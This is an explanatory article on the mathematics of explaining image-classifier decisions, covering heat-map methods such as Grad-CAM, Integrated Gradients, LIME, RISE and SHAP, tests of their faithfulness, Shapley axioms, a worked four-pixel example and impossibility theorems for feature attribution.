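# Mathematical Foundations for Explaining the Decisions of Image Classifiers

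## What an image classifier computes and what explanation methods return

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "sheep", "goldfish" or "tumour". Many classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a large number of coefficients set by automatic training, so reading the program does not show why a picture received its label. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which take a classifier and a picture and indicate the pixels responsible for the label. The usual output is a heat map, also called a saliency map or feature attribution, which gives each pixel a score and shows the scores as colours over the image.

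Chockler and Halpern write in *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) that a good explanation should answer why the network classified the input the way it did. It can raise a user's confidence in the result, and an explanation that makes no sense can point to a fault in the system. They add that it is not clear how to define an explanation, let alone a good one. Researchers in logic, game theory and the theory of causation have tried to define it by stating mathematically what must be true of a set of pixels or scores for it to count as an explanation.

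### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an image as an array of numbers. In the common format, which Birchfield (2026) describes in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, each pixel of a greyscale image holds a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and each pixel of a colour image holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. A colour image 100 pixels wide and 50 high is thus a list of 15,000 numbers.

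A classifier with K possible labels is a function that turns such a list, x, into K scores, one per class. The label is the class with the largest score. Networks commonly apply the softmax function to the scores as a last step, replacing each score z with e^z divided by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so one can read them as class probabilities, as *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) explains. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it never changes the label.

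Explaining a score and explaining a label are different tasks. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method for finding small sets of pixels that preserve a model's output. One of its examples is a photograph of an ice-cream sundae in which a network recognised "ice cream" and "chocolate sauce" with comparable confidence. The method selected pixels on the white scoop at the bottom of the glass when the target was ice cream, and on the brown drizzle on top when it was chocolate sauce. A slight change to a picture like this can change the label while barely changing either score, but on a clearer picture the winning score can fall a long way without changing the label. Heat maps generally describe the score of one chosen class, whereas most of the criteria from logic and causation concern the label.

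An explanation of one decision also covers much less than an explanation of a model. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly et al., 2026) calls an explanation local if it applies to a single image and global if it covers an entire class. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) connects the distinction to two kinds of trust: a doctor may need to trust one prediction enough to act on it, while a hospital that buys the system needs to trust the model on new patients. Features that matter for one image may not matter in general, and vice versa. The 2016 paper tries to give a global view by explaining each image in a representative set, but each of those explanations is still local, as are the heat maps and pixel sets discussed below.

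Methods also differ in how much access to the classifier they require. Chockler and colleagues call a method black-box if it uses only inputs and outputs, white-box if it can read any internal layer, and grey-box if it uses some further information, typically the gradient, that the owner may or may not disclose. The gradient of a class score lists, for every pixel value, how fast the score changes when that value changes slightly. Proprietary systems are common in healthcare, and their owners may disclose only the winning label. This rules out white-box and grey-box methods, as well as black-box methods that need the class probabilities.

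### Masking

Someone with no access to a classifier's internals can still experiment on it. The basic experiment, masking, replaces chosen pixels with other values and runs the classifier again to see whether the output changes. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) mentions setting pixels to zero, blurring them and adding noise. Each of these methods can introduce evidence that was not in the original image. For example, *RISE* warns that a classifier may assign a high probability to "balloon" when an oval region of a photograph appears on a plain canvas.

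The choice of filling can change the result considerably. In a test on ten images, *What Pixels Are Enough?* measured a mean target-class probability of 0.682 on masked pictures with a grey filling and 0.934 with a blurred one. A finding that certain pixels are enough therefore depends on how the others are filled in, and each such filling is a context. Even with a single masking value, a picture with n pixels has 2^n possible maskings, so for any real photograph a method must sample them or search selectively.

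### Five ways to produce a heat map

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) is a white-box method for convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces feature maps, which are coarse grids of numbers that record where in the picture certain learned patterns occur. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of each map, averages these gradients into one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. It returns this gradient-weighted sum of the network's internal activity on a grid of only 14 by 14 cells for VGG and AlexNet, which software then stretches over the picture.

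Integrated Gradients needs the gradient but no internal layers. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline x′, for pictures usually a black image, and move in a straight line to the actual image x, accumulating the gradient on the way. The score of pixel value i is

(x_i − x′_i) × (the average of ∂F/∂x_i along the line from x′ to x),

where F is the network's output for the class, and the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), so that the heat map divides this difference among the pixels.

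LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. It greys out random selections of superpixels and records the class probability for each altered picture. It then fits a linear formula that predicts this probability from which superpixels are visible, giving more weight to pictures close to the original and limiting how many superpixels the formula uses. The colours represent the coefficients of this local linear model, which approximates the classifier near the original picture.

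RISE also masks at random, but without superpixels. Petsiuk and colleagues multiply the picture by many random masks, generated at low resolution and then enlarged, and record the class score each time. A pixel's score is the average class score over the maskings in which that pixel is visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of such methods, describes it as the mean prediction when the pixel is included.

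SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) considers revealing the features of an input one at a time, measures how much the expected output changes as each one appears, and averages that change over all possible orders. This average is the feature's share of the difference between the actual output and the output expected when no feature is known. Exact shares are rarely feasible to compute. Kernel SHAP, one of the paper's approximations, estimates them with a linear fit like LIME's but with different weights.

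### What would make a heat map correct

The five outputs look alike, with warm colours where the scores are high, but the scores are different kinds of quantity. Chockler and colleagues observe that the methods share no common definition of an explanation, so one cannot directly compare a map from RISE with a map from LIME. The central problem is that a heat map comes with no statement of what must be true of the classifier for the map to be correct, so nobody can show that the map is wrong.

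In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) criticize researchers for devising algorithms without first defining the formal problem to be solved. This is circular because "the method defines the problem it solves". Their example is LIME, whose inventors never defined which features it should highlight.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, separate the mathematical form of an explanation from its interpretation, which exists only if the formula captures an intuitive concept and the link between the two is clear. By this standard, a counterfactual explanation, an altered input that receives a different label, has an interpretation because it shows what would need to change to get a different prediction. They argue that heat maps lack one because the various methods are all supposed to measure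 which features are important, yet they give very different answers for the same prediction, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing. Each method may still measure something definite. A RISE score, for instance, is a well-defined conditional average, but nobody has supplied the step from that average to a claim about the decision.

Even the formula may be uncertain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces the differences between methods to choices that users rarely see, such as what the absence of a feature means, which reference input to compare with and which altered inputs count as near. It concludes that no feature attribution is free of assumptions. Vision transformers, for example, process a picture as a sequence of patches and have no feature maps of the kind that Grad-CAM requires, so anyone who applies Grad-CAM to them must decide what to use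 instead. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts well over 100 plausible maps for one standard model. Of the 175 papers it audited, 101 cited only the original Grad-CAM paper or related methods for convolutional networks, which do not specify what to use for transformers.

A common answer to such complaints is that a heat map should be faithful, meaning that it should describe what the model does, whether or not it looks sensible to a human. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, an example that Petsiuk and colleagues use, a faithful map highlights the grass rather than the cow. But a map can be faithful only if it makes a claim about the model that could be true or false. LIME comes closest to providing such a claim, since its linear formula predicts a probability for every greyed-out picture and the error can be measured. Even so, the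 error depends on the superpixels and the weights, and the formula cannot describe some kinds of behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain it.

### Three meanings of "these pixels explain the label"

A heat map is still ambiguous when it is put into words. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of several sheep in which the network ResNet50 predicted the presence of a cow, and they conclude from their heat map that the network confuses the one black sheep with a cow. Suppose that "cow" had been the label, and that someone said the pixels of the black sheep explain it. The speaker might mean that these pixels guarantee the label, whatever the rest of the picture shows. The speaker might instead mean that masking only the black sheep would change the label. Or the speaker might mean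 only that these pixels contributed more to the score for "cow" than any other region did.

Any of these claims can hold without the others. If the photograph had two black sheep, each might guarantee the label, so masking only one would not change it. The label might depend on the animal's legs even though the legs alone would never produce it. The claims also need different tests. One background that changes the label refutes a guarantee, and one masked picture still labelled "cow" refutes the claim that the label would change under that masking. Running the classifier cannot refute a claim about the largest contribution until someone has fixed a formula for contributions, and different formulas can rank the same regions differently.

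The guarantee has stronger and weaker versions, depending on the contexts in which it must hold. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses a weak version, in which the unmasked part of an image suffices if masking the rest does not change the classification. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) computes separate pixel sets for the same image, one sufficient for the label and another both sufficient and necessary, so the pixels a user sees depend on the definition used.

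### A classifier with four pixels

A classifier small enough to check by hand makes these differences exact. It has four pixels, a, b, c and d, each with the value 1 or 0, and two labels, positive and negative. Masking sets a pixel to 0. The label is positive if

(a and b and not d) or (c and d)

and negative otherwise. The image to explain has all four pixels at 1. Writing the values in the order a, b, c, d, this image is 1111. There are 16 possible inputs, of which six are positive. Some of the 16 are these:

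| Input | Pixels masked | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | none | positive | c and d are both 1 |
| 1110 | d | positive | a and b are 1 and d is 0 |
| 1101 | c | negative | d blocks a and b, and c is missing |
| 1100 | c, d | positive | a and b are 1 and d is 0 |
| 0011 | a, b | positive | c and d are both 1 |
| 1010 | b, d | negative | neither condition holds |
| 0000 | all | negative | neither condition holds |

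Pixels c and d together guarantee the positive label, but d without c cancels the effect of a and b. Going from 1100 to 1101 therefore reveals more of the original image but loses the positive label.

Pixels c and d guarantee the label, since 0011, 0111, 1011 and 1111 are all positive. Pixels a and b preserve the label when c and d are masked, since 1100 is positive, but they do not guarantee it, because 1101 is negative. Masking c alone changes the label, but masking d alone does not. These claims are easy to check because 0 is both the masking value and the only alternative to 1, so the 16 possible inputs are exactly the 16 maskings of the image. In a real picture, each colour value has 255 alternatives, and testing one masking value leaves the others untested.

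The RISE formula gives a heat map for the same image. If a positive label counts as 1, a negative label counts as 0, and each pixel is masked independently with probability 1/2, then c scores 5/8, because five of the eight inputs in which c is visible are positive. Pixels a, b and d each score 1/2, because four of the eight inputs in which each is visible are positive. The map would show c in a warm colour and the other three in the same cooler shade, even though c and d together guarantee the label and c and a together do not.

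## How heat-map methods fail tests of faithfulness

Nobody can directly refute a heat map that comes with no claim, so researchers have tested heat maps indirectly. They choose a property that any faithful map should have, such as changing when the model changes, and check whether a method's maps have it. The best-known tests date from 2017 and 2018, and several popular methods failed them. Later work has found faults in some of the tests too, so it matters what each one measures.

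### Randomising the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers. This destroys everything the network learned from its training data, so a map that describes the trained network should look very different afterwards. They randomised the layers one after another, from output to input, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. One of their measures was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated.

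Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation failed the test because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. This method computes the gradient layer by layer from the output back to the input, setting negative values to zero along the way.

Whether Integrated Gradients passes the test depends on how the maps are compared. The outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores. When they kept the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The bird remained visible because the formula multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the picture and the baseline, so even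 a random gradient produces something with the shape of the picture.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. On handwritten digits, its gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed from those of a properly trained network, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The researchers compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. A viewer can easily take the outline of an object in a map as evidence that the network used the object.

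Sarpong and Commey call these tests necessary but not sufficient, so passing them proves much less than failing them. A program that drew a random map, using the network's weights only as the seed for the random number generator, would pass both tests because any change to the weights would give a completely different map.

### Shifting the input

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested whether the heat map stays the same after a change that makes no difference to the model. Their first network classified handwritten digits whose pixels ran from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For the second, they subtracted 1 from every pixel, giving values from −1 to 0, and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. A unit in that layer computes w·x + b, so if every input shifts by m, replacing b with b − w·m leaves the result unchanged. The two networks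 therefore have the same weights and give the same output for every digit.

Kindermans and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that white went from 1 to 0 and black from 0 to −1, and adjusted a second network to compensate. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, but multiplying the gradient by the input did not. In a simple linear model, that method changes the score of a white pixel with weight w from w to 0, and that of a black pixel from 0 to −w. Integrated Gradients failed when the baseline was an image of zeros, which is black in the first encoding and white in the second, but passed when the baseline was the darkest value in the data. The researchers then shifted every image by a chequered pattern and again compensated inside the network. The pattern appeared in the Integrated Gradients map even with the black baseline.

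The maps would have matched if the baseline had shifted along with the pictures. But the user can't tell from the formula which baseline is right, and may not know how someone else prepared the data.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct test is to remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and see how far the classifier's accuracy falls. But the classifier has never seen pictures with missing pixels, so accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50 network labelled 76.68% of ImageNet test pictures correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained a new network on pictures with the same kind of damage, it reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for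 the label was therefore still there, and most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures.

Their test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", builds on this result. It ranks the pixels of every training and test picture by a given method, replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% with the average colour, and trains new networks from scratch on the result. A good ranking should remove the useful pixels first and make accuracy fall quickly. The researchers trained five networks for each combination of method and level, on three collections of images, and used two controls that ignore the model: a random ranking and an edge detector. These are some of the ImageNet accuracies, in per cent:

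| Ranking used for removal | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 |

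Hooker and colleagues write that the three basic methods did worse than random at every level, but in their figures Guided Backpropagation was slightly ahead of random at the 10% level on all three collections. The two methods that did well make 15 noisy copies of the picture and compute a gradient map for each. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of these maps, and VarGrad takes their variance.

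The three tests give quite different verdicts on the same methods:

| Method | Random weights | Shifted input | Removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | passes | passes | worse than random |
| Guided Backpropagation | fails | passes | worse than random above 10% |
| Integrated Gradients | passes only if signs count | passes only with a suitable baseline | worse than random |

These results are compatible because the tests measure different properties. Randomising the weights tests whether the map depends on what the network learned. Guided Backpropagation can fail that test and still pass the input-shift test, because the shift does not change the weights. Retraining tests whether the highlighted pixels carry information about the label that the remaining pixels lack. A gradient map can depend closely on the weights and still highlight pixels whose neighbours carry the same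 information.

### Insertion and deletion curves

Retraining takes a lot of computation, so most evaluations use two less demanding curves that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with RISE. To compute the insertion curve, one starts from a blank or blurred picture, restores the original pixels in order of their score, and records the class probability at each step. If the map gives the important pixels the highest scores, the probability should rise early, so a large area under the curve is good. To compute the deletion curve, one starts from the full picture and masks the pixels in the same order. The probability should then fall early, so a small area is good.

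The four-pixel classifier from the previous section shows how the two can conflict. Its RISE map put c first and left a, b and d tied, so a user could break the tie to get the order c, d, a, b or the order c, a, b, d. With 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, the curves are:

| Order | Insertion, from 0 to 4 pixels | Average | Deletion, from 0 to 4 pixels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
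| c, d, a, b | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.4 |
| c, a, b, d | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 |

The first order does better on insertion because it begins with c and d, which guarantee the label. It does worse on deletion because, once c and d are both masked, a and b are enough to restore the label, and the deletion curve rises again.

The same thing happens with photographs. Chockler and colleagues discuss a picture of a starfish whose pixels they ranked with ReX, their tool for finding small sufficient sets. The ranking had an insertion score of 0.97 and a deletion score of 0.32. They divide each curve by the model's confidence in the full picture, so 0.97 is high, while 0.32 looks poor. The ranking had four separate peaks, and from each they extracted a set of pixels that was enough for "starfish" on its own. Masking the best set leaves three others, so the probability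 stays high while many more pixels are masked. A picture of a bison with only one such region had a deletion score of 0.1.

A ranking would get a low deletion score on the starfish only if it damaged all four regions early, for instance by taking a few pixels from each. That is a reasonable goal, but it differs from finding pixels that are enough for the label. The researchers have a stake in this argument because their tool, ReX, did much better on insertion than on deletion. On ImageNet pictures with ResNet50, it had the best insertion score of nine tools but only the sixth-best deletion score. GradientSHAP, a gradient-based relative of SHAP, came first on deletion with a much lower insertion score than ReX. The starfish example shows that a good ranking can score badly on deletion, but not how much of ReX's average result comes from pictures of this kind.

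A similar problem affects evaluations that correlate the total score of the masked pixels with the fall in the model's confidence. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which deals with satellite and aerial images, points out that masking a few pixels may not change the prediction meaningfully. The model's confidence then hardly falls, so the scores have little to correlate with.

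*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares several criteria, including two scores for a fixed number of top pixels. Sufficiency is the loss of confidence when only those pixels remain, and should be low. Comprehensiveness is the loss when those pixels are removed, and should be high. In the four-pixel example, the label stays the same whether c and d are the only pixels kept or the only ones removed, so this pair gets the best possible sufficiency score and the worst possible comprehensiveness score. The pair c and a gets the worst possible sufficiency score and the best possible comprehensiveness score. Which pair is more faithful therefore depends on what the pair is supposed to show.

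### Disagreement between methods

People who use these methods run into the problem without any formal test. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They mainly meant that the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. They did not mean that the numbers differed, since 24 of them considered the numbers incomparable.

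The researchers turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the number of features that two top-k lists share, divided by k. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored the same ready-made superpixels, agreed closely, with a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Gradient methods, which score single pixels, barely agreed. The rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001.

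The close agreement is weaker support for LIME and Kernel SHAP than it looks, because both fit a linear formula to masked versions of the picture and could easily share a mistake. The low correlation also doesn't prove that either gradient method is wrong, because they compute different quantities.

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners. This time the explanations were for a model that predicts reoffending from seven facts about a defendant. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

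### When the test is at fault

Defenders of a method can blame a bad score on a flaw in the test. This is a strong reply for tests that mask pixels without retraining, because much of the effect can come from the masking itself. Random masking alone cut accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%.

Retraining has its own bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) describes blurring finished heat maps without consulting the model or the pictures. This cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the results in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant meant to remove some of ROAR's distortions. The likely reason is that the test removes pixels in solid blocks when it follows a blurred map. On a collection of bird photographs, a retrained network was 71% accurate after a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% accurate after one random rectangle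 of the same area was removed.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a similar effect. Its method scored slightly below Grad-CAM in a retraining test on small images, and smoothing its maps eliminated the difference.

Song and colleagues also give an example with two pixels in which the correct label depends only on the first. A map that always ranks the first pixel highest gets a perfect retraining score, because a new network cannot learn anything from the second pixel. But the map is the same for every model, including one that uses only the second pixel. ROAR thus measures which pixels carry information about the correct label in the data, and these may differ from the pixels a particular model uses.

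This bias weakens the evidence for the methods that passed the retraining test more than the evidence against those that failed. Removing the pixels that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad ranked highest tended to remove whole objects, so part of their lead over scattered random pixels may come from the shape of the holes. Random rectangles would have been a harder control. The bias does not explain why Integrated Gradients did worse than random pixels, which are as far from a solid block as possible. One possible explanation is that the holes reveal the label. If a map traces the outline of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped gap that a new network can learn to recognise.

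The reply about masking does not help Guided Backpropagation, because the randomisation test masks nothing. That test has also been criticised, notably in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which presents a new heat-map method, acknowledges important shortcomings in such tests and uses one only as a complementary check. Even so, a map that barely changes when all the weights are randomised cannot help anyone find out what the network learned.

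Recent work has also tried to replace scores with guarantees. Changes to a picture too small for a human to see can drastically alter its heat map without changing the label. To guard against this, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to the picture many times and record how often each pixel lands in the top K% of the map. They certify a pixel as important if its probability of landing there is above a threshold τ. The verdict holds for every picture within a distance σΦ⁻¹(τ) of the original, where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Because the probabilities are estimated by sampling, the certificate holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

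In a comparison of 12 methods on five ImageNet models, RISE and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (which passes the output score backwards through the layers) offered the best balance of stability, localisation and faithfulness. The certificate covers only stability, so a method that highlighted the central square of every picture would have all its pixels certified.

*XAI-Units* (2025) notes that, without known correct scores, the usual measures give only a rough idea of how a method compares with its competitors. If a method came with a statement of what its map means, one could derive the test from that statement, and a failure would count against the method.

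### How the field checks its explanations

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve.

A language model coded the papers by answering yes-or-no questions about each one. The researchers checked 25 randomly chosen paper-question pairs by hand and agreed with the model on 88% of them. With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could be anywhere between about 70% and 96%. The estimate that 11% of papers have definitions is therefore rough, since even a 12% error rate is as large as the estimate itself. The estimate also covers the whole field, and only 18% of the papers were about feature attribution or saliency maps.

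The researchers also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most common choice, at 70.6%, but its users relied on 16 techniques. More than half of respondents chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29.4% because of the rigorous research behind it. Asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. About three quarters still found the explanations moderately or significantly helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to take part, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

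## Axioms for scoring pixels and what they do not guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test of heat maps that separated three possible causes of a bad result: unnatural masked pictures, a faulty model and a faulty explanation method. They therefore began with axioms, which are properties that any reasonable set of pixel scores should have, and looked for methods that satisfy them. SHAP rests on the same idea. If one accepts the axioms, they determine which formula to use, but several theorems limit what a user can learn about the classifier from the resulting scores.

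### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in the early 1950s for players who earn a payoff together. In a picture, the players are pixels or superpixels, and a value function v assigns a payoff v(S) to every set S of them. Usually v(S) is the model's output when only the pixels in S are known, so whoever defines v must decide what to do with the others. The simplest choice is to give them the values of a baseline, such as black. With n pixels, the score of pixel i is the sum, over all sets S that do not contain i, of

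[ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

If the pixels are revealed one at a time, the first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the pixels in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in output when i is added to S.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) recounts the classical result that only this formula satisfies four axioms:

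- Summation property: the scores add up to the payoff of all pixels together, minus the payoff of none.
- Symmetry: two pixels that always make the same difference get the same score.
- Dummy: a pixel that never makes a difference gets 0.
- Linearity: if a value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

Lundberg and Lee used a different list of axioms for SHAP, including consistency. This axiom says that if the model changes so that a pixel contributes at least as much to every set as before, the pixel's score must not fall. They claimed that consistency makes symmetry redundant. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample, so one has to assume symmetry separately.

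The formula is practical only when there are few players. Van Batenburg illustrates it with a picture cut into four quarters, for which 16 masked pictures are enough. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 players, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that revealing them in even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Integrated Gradients needs between 20 and 300 runs.

### The path behind Integrated Gradients

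Sundararajan and colleagues derive their method from two further axioms. The first, sensitivity, requires that if the picture and the baseline differ in only one value and the model's outputs for them differ, that value gets a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. With baseline 0 and input 2, the output changes by 1, but the gradient at 2 is 0. The second, implementation invariance, requires equal scores for two networks that give the same output for every input, however they compute it. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation violates this axiom.

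Adding up gradients along a path satisfies both, even if the path is not straight. For any smooth path γ(t) that starts at the baseline when t = 0 and ends at the picture when t = 1, the score of value i is

∫ (∂F/∂x_i at the point γ(t)) × (dγ_i/dt) dt, for t from 0 to 1.

Integrated Gradients is the special case in which the path is a straight line. No other single path always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values, but an average over several paths can. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline does this by averaging over all the paths that switch one pixel at a time from its baseline value to its actual value.

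Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can give different scores. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the actual input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the whole change of 1 to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the line from the baseline to the actual input. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2, because the output rises only once both inputs have changed from their baseline values, and each is the last to change in half of the orderings. Sundararajan and colleagues write that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

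### Scores for the four-pixel classifier

With 0 as the baseline for the four-pixel classifier, let v(S) be 1 if the label is positive when only the pixels in S are visible, and 0 otherwise. The pixels can be revealed in 24 orders. Pixel c turns the label positive in 12 of them, and a and b do so in four each. Pixel d turns it positive in six orders, but turns it negative in the two where a and b are already visible and c is not, so its net count is four. Dividing by 24 gives a score of 1/2 for c and 1/6 for each of the other pixels.

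Together, c and d guarantee the label, while a and b secure it only if d is masked. Someone who saw only these scores would miss this difference and think that d plays the same part as a and b. The difference disappears because of the linearity axiom. The two conditions for a positive label never hold together, so the output equals cd + ab(1 − d). In the first term, c and d get 1/2 each. In the second, a and b get 1/6 each, and d gets −1/3 for cancelling their effect. Linearity requires adding the two parts, which leaves d with 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, the same score as a and b.

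Integrated Gradients also needs outputs for grey values between 0 and 1, which the classifier's definition does not supply. If the polynomial cd + ab(1 − d) supplies them, the scores equal the Shapley values. The polynomial cd² + ab(1 − d) gives the same label for all 16 inputs, but c and d then score 1/3 each, while a and b stay at 1/6. This does not violate implementation invariance, because the two polynomials differ on grey values. The scores can therefore depend on a network's outputs for pictures that never occur.

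### Properties that no heat map can combine

In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) show that two desirable properties of heat maps conflict for piecewise-linear networks, which follow one linear formula w·x + b in each region of the input space. Many image classifiers are piecewise linear because they are built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with 0. The first property, weak dependence, requires the heat map to depend only on w and b within each region, so it is the same for every picture in that region. The second, a looser form of the summation property, requires the heat map and the picture to be enough to calculate the output.

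No heat map has both properties for all such networks. For a picture with D values, the linear formula has D + 1 numbers (D weights and a bias b), but a heat map has only D.

Their numerical example shows the effect on Integrated Gradients. The output is x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With baseline (0, 0), the scores are:

| Input | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
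|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

All three inputs lie in the second region, where the output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂, but the ranking reverses between the first row and the last. The scores correctly show where the total came from, since the line from the baseline also passes through the first region, but they are misleading about the effect of a small change in the input.

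Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the conflict by scoring the network's biases as well as the pixels. In a ReLU network, if each pixel value and each bias is multiplied by the output's gradient with respect to it, the products sum exactly to the output. These "full-gradients" have both properties. But showing them as one picture requires merging them into a heat map, and the theorem applies to that map.

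*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers several models at once and proves that when features are correlated, no ranking can include them all, be faithful to each model and stay stable across models. The proof, verified in the proof-checking language Lean, assumes only that equally good models can rely on the features differently. The theorem clearly applies to heat maps, because neighbouring pixels are usually strongly correlated.

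### What a user can infer from the scores

The most general negative result comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider a user who wants to know how a model behaves near a given picture when one pixel value moves by at most δ and everything else stays fixed. The user has two candidate answers, for instance that the output rises as the pixel gets brighter or that it falls, and must choose between them using only the scores. They ask whether any rule for choosing works for every model that fits one of the candidates.

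The theorem assumes that the scoring method has the summation property, with either a single picture or an average over many as the baseline. It also assumes a form of linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature must get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP satisfies both assumptions, and Integrated Gradients does so under mild smoothness conditions.

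A further assumption is that at least part of the baseline lies outside the interval the user is asking about. A black baseline meets this condition for a bright pixel but not for a black one. In the latter case, though, Integrated Gradients gives the pixel a score of 0 for every model, so the score is no more informative than when the condition holds.

Finally, the class of possible models must contain models that behave in either candidate way inside the interval and follow straight lines outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition. The theorem does not cover the four-pixel classifier because its pixels have only two values.

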